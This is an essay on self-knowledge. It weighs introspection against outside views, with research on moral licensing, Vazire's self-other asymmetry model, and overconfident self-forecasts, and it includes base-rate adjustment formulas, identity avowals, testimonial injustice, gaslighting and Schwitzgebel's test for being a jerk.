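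Having a clear view of oneself may also affect how one behaves. *Know Yourself*, an article about research at the Kellogg School of Management, describes a study in which 149 people completed a questionnaire on self-concept clarity. Three months later, those with lower clarity were more likely to say they would do things like return a used shirt to a shop or let someone else take the blame for their mistake. In another study, the researchers led some people to think they were unclear about who they were, and these people were more likely to cheat for money on a coin-flip task.

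The coin-flip result is more useful because it involved actual cheating and the researchers had changed how clearly people saw themselves. But clarity is closely correlated with self-esteem, so making people feel confused about themselves may also have made them feel worse, which could have affected their behavior. Signing a pledge that lying and cheating were wrong stopped the cheating regardless of how clearly people saw themselves, which suggests that a reminder of a standard can have the same effect as a settled identity. Clarity also seems to have helped only when people already held the relevant value. Liberals with a clear view of themselves were more willing to do extra work in support of gender-neutral bathrooms, but clarity made no difference among conservatives, who didn't see this as a moral issue.

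The listening example can show how such effects would change the value of conviction. When a wish affected everyone equally, 900 of 1,000 good listeners and 775 of 1,000 poor ones were sure that they listened well, so a sure person had a 54% chance of being right. If being sure turns a fifth of those 775 into good listeners, then 1,055 of the 1,675 sure people are good listeners. The chance rises to 63%, though more than a third of the sure people are still wrong. If being sure instead makes a tenth of the 900 good listeners complacent enough to become poor ones, and no poor listeners improve, the chance falls to 48%.

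### When a good self-image loosens conduct

Psychologists call one form of this complacency moral licensing. People who have just done something good, or thought of themselves as good, sometimes behave worse afterwards. In a 2009 experiment, Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin asked people to write about themselves using either flattering words, such as "generous" and "kind", or unflattering ones, such as "greedy", then invited them to pledge money to charity. Those who used the flattering words pledged $1.07 on average, while those who used the unflattering ones pledged $5.30.

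If this were typical, believing in one's own generosity would tend to make the belief false. But the experiment was small, and Blanken and colleagues failed three times to reproduce moral licensing with the same method. Their 2015 meta-analysis of 91 studies found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. Kuper and Bott (2019) corrected that estimate for journals' tendency to publish positive results and got 0.18 or roughly zero, depending on the method. A later meta-analysis by Rotella and colleagues found much more licensing when other people could see the good deed, so licensing may have more to do with reputation than with what people privately think of themselves.

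Moral licensing is therefore a possible exception. It is most plausible when someone treats a good trait as an achievement rather than a commitment. A man who thinks "I am generous" because he has given enough this year can feel free to stop giving. If he saw generosity as a commitment, he would still have to give next year.

### Four claims and how much of each is up to the speaker

"I am a vegetarian" fits the objection best. A person who keeps trying not to eat meat will succeed, except when it is hidden in something like stock. It would be a mistake to tell someone who has just given up meat that the claim is probably false because most people eat meat. Even so, a person can make the claim sincerely and be wrong. Haddad and Tanzman (2003) examined an American survey in which people reported everything they ate on two separate days, and found that about two thirds of those who called themselves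 vegetarians had eaten meat. Some may use the word for a diet that includes a little chicken, and others may have sincerely meant to avoid meat but eaten it anyway.

Someone who says "I am brave" can only partly make it true. She can resolve to act despite her fear, and practice helps, which is why fire services run drills. Believing that she is brave may also lead her to take risks that she learns from. But she could freeze beside a burning car without choosing to. The claim also covers her past behavior, which she can't change. Her conviction can reasonably support her next attempt, but it adds little evidence that she is brave beyond what she has already done.

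A speaker can do little to make "I am a gifted musician" true. A girl who believes it may practise longer and become very good, but practice can't give her the unusual natural ability that "gifted" implies. The claim also compares her with other musicians, whose ability she doesn't control. The discount for investment therefore applies in full to this claim, but only partly to "I am going to be a much better musician".

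Someone who says "I would never betray a friend" may be making a promise or a prediction. Keeping the promise is largely up to her, and a friend might reasonably be hurt if she said how likely she was to keep it. The prediction covers decades and temptations she hasn't yet faced, and people predicting their own conduct tend to give too much weight to their present intentions. A friend can take her firmness as a sign that she means it now, but has to judge from her past conduct whether she will keep to it.

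Whether Nora is right that she is a good listener is also only partly up to her. She can decide to put her phone away and stop interrupting, but she can't simply decide to understand people, and whether they feel understood depends partly on them.

### Claims of gender and sexual identity

Many people think that when someone says they are a woman, or gay, others should accept it. Philosophers disagree about whether this is because the speaker can't be wrong, because overruling them would be unethical, or because saying it helps to make it true.

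In *Trans Identities and First-Person Authority* (2009), Talia Mae Bettcher argues that people's authority over their own attitudes is ethical. People can deceive themselves about their attitudes, so this authority can't depend on always knowing best. They have it because avowing an attitude is something they do and take responsibility for. A host who tells a guest "you don't really want to go home" may be right about the guest's wishes, but is still taking over a decision that belongs to the guest. Bettcher also distinguishes the belief that one belongs to a category from a deeper sense of identity, which concerns what a person cares about and stands for. On this account, an avowal is accurate if it truly expresses the person's attitudes, but others should normally respect it without waiting for proof.

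Robin Dembroff and Catharine Saint-Croix's *'Yep, I'm Gay'* (2019) describes agential identities, the self-identities that people make available to others. A man may be attracted to men but tell nobody and live as though he were straight. When he comes out, he reports a fact and also starts to occupy an identity that other people can recognise and respond to. That agential identity is accurate if he sees himself as gay and lets others see it, which is a separate question from whether he is attracted to men.

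Critics such as Alex Byrne and Kathleen Stock hold that women are adult human females. On their view, whether someone is right to call themselves a woman depends on their sex, so they can be sincere and certain and still be mistaken. Bettcher has argued that "woman" has more than one meaning, and that trans communities use it in a way that includes trans women. Critics reply that this changes the subject from the word's ordinary meaning. The two sides disagree about what it takes to be a woman, and neither can settle that by citing how sure a trans woman or her critics are.

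We can allow for mistakes without accepting the critics' definition. Katharine Jenkins understands gender identity as an internal "map" that guides a person through the social world as someone of a particular gender. A person could in principle misread their own map, but Jenkins thinks there are strong ethical reasons to accept what people say about it. Similarly, if sexual orientation is a lasting pattern of attraction, people can be wrong about it, and many gay people say they once sincerely believed they were straight. Lisa Diamond followed 79 non-heterosexual women for ten years, and about two thirds changed the label they used for themselves at least once. Their earlier labels weren't necessarily wrong, because their attractions may have changed or a new word may have suited them better.

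Respecting a claim is different from treating the speaker's certainty as evidence. Bettcher's ethical argument gives a listener reason to accept what a stranger says about their identity, even if the stranger is hesitant. Certainty can also be good evidence about identity. Many gay people grew up with strong reasons to want to be straight, such as fear of losing their families. Certainty is weaker evidence when someone wants the belief to be true, but that gives no reason to doubt someone who became sure they were gay while hoping they weren't.

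## When an outside view beats introspection

Nora thinks she is a good listener, and her sister thinks she isn't. Nora relies largely on introspection, remembering that she felt interested and meant to be kind. Her sister takes an outside view, which means judging a person from their behaviour, other people's reports or base rates. Nora could take one too, by asking her friends or recording her conversations. Which view deserves more trust depends on the question; for example, people can tell whether they have a headache without asking anyone else.

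### Which traits other people judge better

The best-known account of who to trust about a person's traits is the self-other knowledge asymmetry model, from Vazire's *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010). It sorts traits by how easily other people can observe them and by how good or bad they are to have. The model predicts that people judge themselves better than others do on traits that are hard to observe, such as anxiety, because they can feel their own anxiety and their friends can't. It predicts that others do better on strongly evaluative traits, such as intelligence, because people have more at stake when judging themselves.

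To test this, Vazire had 165 people rate themselves and collected ratings of each from four friends and up to four strangers. The participants then did laboratory tasks. According to Vazire's own account of the study, published by the National Humanities Center, she measured anxiety by having participants give a speech about what they liked and disliked about their own bodies. A stern-looking experimenter told them that experts would evaluate it, and coders later watched the video for nervous hand and mouth movements. She used other measures for the remaining traits.

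| Kind of trait | Traits tested | Whose ratings were more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to observe | Anxiety, self-esteem | The person's own |
| Easy to observe | Assertiveness, talkativeness | No difference |
| Strongly evaluative | Intelligence, creativity | Friends' |

The result for anxiety is impressive because the coders could score only visible signs of it, which should have helped the friends.

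According to Vazire, in *Knowing Others and Being Known*, some people overestimated themselves on strongly evaluative traits such as intelligence and others underestimated themselves, so their self-ratings had almost no relationship to reality. Friends often gave more flattering ratings than people gave themselves. Their ratings were still more accurate, because they were too high by a similar amount for everyone and so the cleverest people still received the highest ratings.

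Nora therefore can't correct her opinion of herself by always lowering it by the same amount. Having a stake in a belief about themselves can lead people to rate themselves too high or too low, and a woman who is sure she is stupid may need her friends' opinion as much as one who is sure she is brilliant. Vazire and Carlson (2011) point out in *Others Sometimes Know Us Better Than We Know Ourselves* that people also lack some of the relevant information. Nora, for example, has never seen the face she makes while listening to someone else.

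The model does not make clear who best judges traits that are both hard to observe and strongly evaluative, such as insecurity. Replying to commentators at the National Humanities Center (2010), Vazire suggested that strangers and even friends have difficulty detecting these traits, and that the best judge is probably someone very close, such as a spouse.

### Comparing people with recordings of their daily lives

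Laboratory tasks may not show how people usually behave, so Vazire and Mehl (2008), in *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, used the recorder that switches itself on every twelve and a half minutes. They first asked 61 residents of Austin, Texas, how accurately people can judge how much they do each of 25 everyday things, and how accurately they can judge this for someone they know well. The residents thought people knew themselves better on everything except laughing, where they saw no real difference.

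Vazire and Mehl compared recordings of about 80 students with the students' own ratings and with ratings by friends, parents and partners. Over 20 behaviours, each set of ratings had an average correlation of 0.26 with the recordings. Ratings from a single friend did almost as well, at 0.23.

| Behaviour | Student's own rating | Informants' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Watching television | 0.55 | 0.39 |
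| Listening to music | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Arguing | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Attending class | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Talking one-to-one | −0.06 | 0.25 |
| Being outdoors | 0.11 | 0.05 |

Only the differences for arguing, attending class and talking one-to-one were statistically significant, and with 20 comparisons, about one should be significant by chance. The averages are more dependable, but they slightly disadvantage the informants, because many were parents or friends from home who didn't see the student's life on campus. The students could also have made their own ratings come true over the four days.

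Students and informants were often right about different things. Combining their ratings raised the average correlation to 0.33, though part of the increase is an artefact, because a formula fits the sample it came from slightly better than it would fit a new one. The recordings also measured how much people did things, not how well, so they could show how often Nora talks to one friend at a time but not whether the friend felt understood.

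An earlier laboratory study by Gosling and colleagues, which Vazire and Mehl describe, is closer to Nora's case. People who took part in a discussion accurately reported some of their own acts, such as telling a joke, but not their interruptions. One of Nora's reasons for thinking she listens well is "I rarely interrupt", which may be among the reasons she is least able to check by memory.

### How well the model has held up

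Other studies support the claim that people who know someone well judge that person at least as accurately as the person does. In a 1996 study by Kolar and colleagues, acquaintances' ratings correlated on average at 0.44 with behaviour in the laboratory, compared with 0.28 for self-ratings. W. W. Norton's *Accurate Self-Knowledge* notes that the acquaintances did better in nearly every comparison, including on how often people started a joke and how much they felt cheated by life.

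Vazire and Mehl cite a study of people with heart failure in which spouses' ratings of how well the patient could cope predicted survival over four years, even after researchers accounted for the patients' own ratings. In another study, spouses' ratings of a patient's hostility correlated with the severity of calcium deposits in the patient's coronary arteries, while patients' ratings of their own hostility did not. Patients can't deliberately change their calcium deposits to match someone's description of them, which removes one of the usual doubts about such comparisons.

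Studies that found people judge themselves better than others do mostly measured accuracy by what those people later said about themselves. In one, people predicted events in their own lives better than their friends and relatives did, but the researchers relied on those same people to report six months later what had happened. As in the attitude studies that relied on self-reports, their answers could be consistent without being accurate.

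The evidence on *which* traits others judge better is weaker. In *Evaluating the predictive validity of personality trait judgments*, Beer and Vazire (2017) recorded 87 people over two days in what they called a preliminary test of the model, and found modest effects. *Extending the self-other knowledge asymmetry (SOKA) model* (2023) applied it to the traits involved in personality disorders, using 670 undergraduates and a clinical sample of 158 people. The model's predictions were accurate in 10 of 18 analyses. In *Love isn't blind*, Manis (2022) covers a study of couples which found that romantic partners judged people's abilities about as accurately as the people judged their own. The model implies that the partners should have been more accurate, since abilities are strongly evaluative.

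So Nora has good reason to take her friends' opinions as seriously as her own. Because good listening is desirable, the model also gives her a weaker reason to rank their opinions above hers.

### Predicting one's own good deeds

People's forecasts of their own conduct are easier to check than their opinions of their character, because the forecasts can be compared with what they later do. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, made this comparison on several occasions, including the campus charity drive. Dunning (2013), in *The paradox of knowing*, gives the figures for three studies of this kind.

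| What students predicted | Said they would do it | Predicted for their peers | Did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a daffodil for a cancer charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Voting in a US presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |
| Cooperating with a partner in a laboratory game | 84% | 64% | 61% |

The students slightly overestimated how likely their peers were to buy a daffodil, and greatly overestimated how likely they were to buy one themselves. At most, just over half of those who expected to buy one did. Epley and Dunning's last two studies found that part of this difference in accuracy arose because people used base rates to predict what others would do but were unwilling to use them to predict their own behavior.

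People also understand how situations affect others better than how situations affect themselves. Balcetis and Dunning asked students what they would do if a research assistant spilled a box of jigsaw pieces. The students thought they would be about 90% likely to help, whether they were alone or in a group of three. They expected other people's rate of helping to fall from 72% when alone to 50% in a group. When the researchers staged the accident, 50% of people helped when alone and 23% in a group. The students correctly predicted that a group would discourage other people from helping, but didn't expect it to affect themselves. Their predictions for others were still more than 20 points too high, so a count of what people have done is a better guide than a prediction of what they will do.

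The error isn't universal. At a summer school in Mallorca, children predicted how many sweets they would give to other children, and a week later they had the chance to give them. Children from more individualist countries, such as Britain, gave far fewer than they had predicted, while those from more collectivist countries, such as Spain, gave on average as many as they had predicted. Both groups accurately predicted their peers' generosity.

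### Being biased and still informative

Overconfident forecasts can still be informative. In a 2006 paper subtitled *Enhanced Discrimination but Exacerbated Bias*, Epley and Dunning found that self-knowledge improved discrimination, which means giving higher forecasts to the people who go on to act, but worsened bias, which means the average forecast is too high or too low. One likely reason for the greater bias is that knowing a lot about one case draws attention away from how most cases turn out.

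Suppose that 90 out of 100 people say they will vote but only 61 do, and that the ten who said they wouldn't all stay at home. The forecasts overestimate turnout by 29 percentage points, but they still contain information. Most of it comes from the ten who said they wouldn't vote, because they were all correct. Learning that someone said they would vote raises the chance that they will only from 61% to 68%.

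Other people need little information to tell who will do something from who won't about as well as the people themselves can. In one of the voting studies, people's forecasts of whether they would vote correlated 0.51 with whether they did. Forecasts by strangers who had read five facts about each person's view of the election correlated 0.48. Observers who know the person can do better still when the matter is important. Dunning cites research in which roommates and parents predicted the length of a student's romance more accurately than the student did.

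People may also know how good they are relative to others and still make overconfident predictions of their own results. In *Unskilled and optimistic*, Simons found this among bridge players.

### Why strong intentions mislead

In 2006 Derek Koehler and Connie Poon explained people's errors in predicting their own behavior without appealing to vanity. They argued that people start from how strongly they intend to do something now, and adjust too little for whatever makes the intention easy or hard to carry out. A donor's intention is evidence that they will donate, but the clinic's opening hours can matter as much.

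In one of their experiments, students estimated how likely they were to complete an online survey for a student's research project. Telling some of them that their help was crucial strengthened their intentions and raised their forecasts but had little effect on how many took part. A reminder just before the survey opened hardly changed the forecasts but substantially increased participation. In *Great Expectations*, a University of Waterloo thesis, Wudarzewski similarly found that people usually benefited from a reminder but undervalued it beforehand.

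Koehler and Poon tested the account further with Roger Buehler in 2014. They asked shoppers leaving a large hardware store with supplies for a home or gardening project how likely they were to finish it within 30 days. Among the 130 shoppers they later reached, the average forecast had been 92%, but 75% said they had finished. In a telephone survey, 266 people chose a project or leisure activity they hadn't started and hoped to complete within three months. Their average forecast was 67%, but only 31% completed it. People over forty were no more realistic than younger ones.

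Thinking about what could go wrong didn't help. Some participants rated likely obstacles and competing demands before making a forecast, and their forecasts were no lower than other people's. In the telephone survey, people who looked back three months later didn't think obstacles had mattered more than they had expected. They seem to have allowed for the problems they could foresee, but still relied on a strong intention as though nothing unforeseen would happen. In a third study, 266 students eligible to give blood predicted whether they would do so. Reading a detailed list of things that could help or hinder them made them agree more that such things might matter, but their forecasts stayed just as closely tied to their intentions.

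The telephone survey also supported the idea that stronger intentions bring more overconfidence. The evidence from the hardware store was less clear, because nearly 80% of the shoppers gave their intention the highest rating. Both studies relied on people's own reports of whether they had finished, so the true completion rates may have been lower.

In the hardware store study, 87 of the 130 shoppers put their chance of finishing at 100%, and 74 of those 87 finished. Of all the shoppers who finished, 76% had been completely sure, compared with 41% of those who didn't, a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. Of the 43 who had allowed for some chance of failure, 24 finished, which gives a ratio of 0.41. Doubt was therefore stronger evidence of not finishing than certainty was of finishing, as in the worked example about wishes.

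### Combining a forecast with the base rate

Someone who wants the best estimate of what they will do needn't choose between their own forecast and the base rate. They can start from the base rate and move part of the way towards what they believe about themselves:

*estimate = base rate + k × (your forecast − average self-forecast)*

Suppose 50% of people who plan to exercise three times a week are still doing it after a month, and that on average such people put their chances at 80%. Nora puts hers at 90%. If *k* is 0.3, her estimate should be 50 + 0.3 × (90 − 80), or 53%. Someone who gave themselves a 60% chance should expect 44%.

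People are most likely to leave out the comparison with the average self-forecast. Without it, Nora would move 30% of the way from 50% to her own 90% and arrive at 62%. But 30 of the 40 points between 50% and 90% are optimism that she shares with nearly everyone who makes such a plan, including those who give up, so only the other ten distinguish her from them.

The fraction *k* depends on how well forecasts discriminate. To estimate it, a researcher has to collect forecasts from many people, find out what they did, and fit a straight line to the results. The slope of the line is *k*, and it can also be calculated from the correlation *r* between forecasts and outcomes:

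*k = r × (standard deviation of outcomes ÷ standard deviation of forecasts)*

The standard deviation measures how spread out a set of numbers is. For something people either do or don't do, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share who do it. The two 2014 studies provide enough information for a rough calculation.

| | Hardware store | Telephone survey |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 75% | 31% |
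| Average self-forecast | 92% | 67% |
| Correlation of forecasts with outcomes | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Estimated *k* | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Estimate for someone who says 100% | 81% | 46% |

The estimate of 81% is fairly close to the 85% of completely sure shoppers who finished. The two values of *k* also show that 0.3 isn't universal, so a person who uses a fraction from a study of home repairs to predict whether they will keep a secret is guessing.

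Choosing the base rate also takes judgement. The hardware store shoppers, who had already bought their materials, finished far more often than people who had only named a project, although the projects and time limits also differed. A reference group is more useful the more closely it resembles the person's situation, provided it is large enough to be informative. The person's own past plans are often the best group. Someone who has made twenty similar plans and carried out six has a base rate of 30%. According to Dunning, students sensibly rely on past results when predicting someone else's exam score, but give too much weight to the score they are aiming for when predicting their own.

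A person can also check how reliable their certainty is by writing down forecasts about their own behavior and comparing them with what they later do. If Nora was 90% sure she would do each of 20 things and did 12 of them, her 90% forecasts came true 60% of the time. Her confidence, like a witness's, is most informative if she records it before getting any feedback.

The rule is for predicting, so it suits a friend deciding whether to rely on Nora, or Nora deciding whether to pay for a year at the gym. It isn't a reason to try less hard. As Marušić argues, someone making a resolution is deciding what to do as well as forecasting it.

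### What informants miss

People usually ask friends who like them, so a friend's "you're a wonderful listener" is only weak evidence. Friends are better at ranking people than at rating them, so Nora would learn more by asking which of five mutual friends listens best. *Self-knowledge of perceiver effects* notes that people have stable differences in how positively they see others. Comparisons help with this too, because Nora can learn little about herself from the praise of someone who praises everybody.

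More informants help only if they don't all repeat the same reputation. Suppose that *n* people rate someone, that each person's ratings have a correlation of *r* with the truth, and that any two people's ratings have a correlation of *s* with each other. The correlation of their average rating with the truth is:

*r × √(n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)s))*

In the recording study, *r* was 0.23 for a single friend. If ten friends agree only moderately, with an *s* of 0.32, the figure for their average rating rises to 0.37. If they have talked about Nora so much that *s* is 0.9, it rises to 0.24, barely more than for one friend.

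Outsiders are also poorly placed to judge feelings. Vazire describes a woman called Laura who says she is shy, although her friends say she isn't. Laura probably talks a fair amount and enjoys company, but worries the whole time about what people think of her. Her friends are right about her behaviour and she is right about her anxiety, and they disagree because "shy" can refer to either.

A whole community can make this mistake. Dunning cites research on college students who had private reservations about heavy drinking but didn't realise that others shared them, so they went along with the crowd. An observer who judged only from the students' behaviour would have concluded that most of them were happy with the drinking. In such a case the outside view is wrong about nearly everybody, while each student's introspection is right about their own attitude.

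### When people override what others say about themselves

People can mistake stereotypes for base rates. An interviewer who assumes that an older applicant will be slow with computers may think he is allowing for what is typical. His assumption may be false of older people in general. Even if it is true, it should count for little once the applicant has shown what she can do, just as Nora's own record of kept plans should replace the average for everyone.

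Some of the clearest harm comes from overriding people's reports of their own pain, where they have the most authority about themselves. In 2016 Kelly Hoffman and colleagues studied 222 white medical students and trainee doctors in the United States. About half endorsed at least one false belief about biological differences between Black and white people, such as that Black people have thicker skin. Those who did tended to rate a Black patient's pain as lower than a white patient's and to recommend less appropriate treatment. They were confident in a mistaken outside view of pain that the patient had direct evidence of.

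In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls this kind of wrong testimonial injustice, which she defines as giving a speaker less credibility than they deserve because of prejudice about who they are. It mainly harms the speaker as someone who knows things, though the listener also loses information. People who often experience it may stop telling others what they know, or lose confidence in it.

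Talaifar et al. (2020) conclude that people with low self-esteem, low status and little power are the most misunderstood, and report that their own attempts to improve understanding of people with low self-esteem mostly failed. An outside view is therefore likely to be least reliable when it is about someone with the least standing to correct it. For example, a manager's opinion of a cleaner's character deserves more suspicion than the opinion of the cleaner's colleagues.

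Gaslighting is worse, because it attacks a person's trust in their own judgement. The word comes from Patrick Hamilton's play *Gas Light*, in which a husband tries to convince his wife that she is losing her mind. When he secretly uses the lights upstairs, she notices the gas lamps dimming and comes to doubt what she has seen. Someone like him could now misuse research on the limits of introspection, dismissing any complaint by saying "People don't know their own motives", which is a reasonable summary of some experiments.

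Two differences help to separate honest correction from manipulation. The first is that an honest critic offers evidence the person can check, such as "you looked at your phone four times while I was telling you about the biopsy". Someone who is gaslighting asks to be believed over what the person has seen or felt, and discourages them from checking with anyone else. The second is what the critic has at stake. Nora's sister may have a grudge, but the husband in the play has a crime to hide. Neither test is perfect, since a manipulator can collect true examples and a well-meaning friend may have only an impression.

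Even an outsider who is right about what someone wants doesn't always have the right to decide for them. The host in Bettcher's example may be right that the guest wants to stay, but should still fetch the coat when the guest asks to leave.

### How to tell whether you are a jerk

Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher who doubts that people know much about their own moral character, has written about how to tell whether you are a jerk, a question on which both introspection and other people tend to fail. In his account, a jerk culpably fails to appreciate the perspectives of the people around him, treating them as tools to use or fools to put up with rather than as equals with views worth considering. Schwitzgebel guesses that there is roughly no correlation between how much of a jerk someone is and how much of a jerk they think they are.

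That is a guess, but Vazire's results make it plausible. Being a jerk is about as evaluative as a trait can be, and in her 2010 reply Vazire agreed with Schwitzgebel that people have little insight into their moral character. Being a jerk also makes it harder to recognize that you are one, because the best evidence is how you affect other people, and a jerk is by definition bad at appreciating how things look to them. He remembers his own behavior as a series of sensible reactions to foolish people.

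Asking others should help a jerk recognise that he is one, but being a jerk also makes honest criticism harder to get and to accept. People avoid criticising someone who is likely to lash out or sneer. If a colleague does speak up, the jerk has little respect for her opinion and so little reason to accept it. The people whose opinions he does respect, such as his boss, may be those he takes care to treat well. He could collect several sincere, favourable reports from people who have never seen how he treats others, such as waiters.

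Schwitzgebel suggests that people who wonder whether they are jerks look at how everyone else appears to them, rather than at themselves or their critics. Someone who always seems to be surrounded by fools, bores and incompetents, and who often feels like the only reasonable person in the room, may be seeing the world as a jerk does. This method still uses introspection, but on a question people have less reason to answer falsely. A jerk who would never admit to being inconsiderate may readily say that his colleagues are useless. The research on perceiver effects offers some support, since people had some idea of whether they see others more or less favourably than most people do.

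Nobody seems to have tested whether the method identifies jerks. It could wrongly flag a considerate nurse on a badly run ward, who may be right that her managers are incompetent, or a depressed person who sees hostility everywhere but treats nobody badly. It could also miss a charming manipulator who finds other people delightful because they are so easy to use. The result is stronger evidence if it stays the same after the person changes jobs or cities, because the people around them are then different.

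A person worried by the answer can look for evidence that depends less on opinion. He can ask a friend to count his interruptions at dinner, since people are poor at noticing their own. He can check whether he knows anything about the lives of those who work for him, or let them comment anonymously through somebody they trust. He can also try to remember the last time a junior colleague told him he was wrong. If none has for a year, he shouldn't take their silence as agreement, because they may have learned not to bother.
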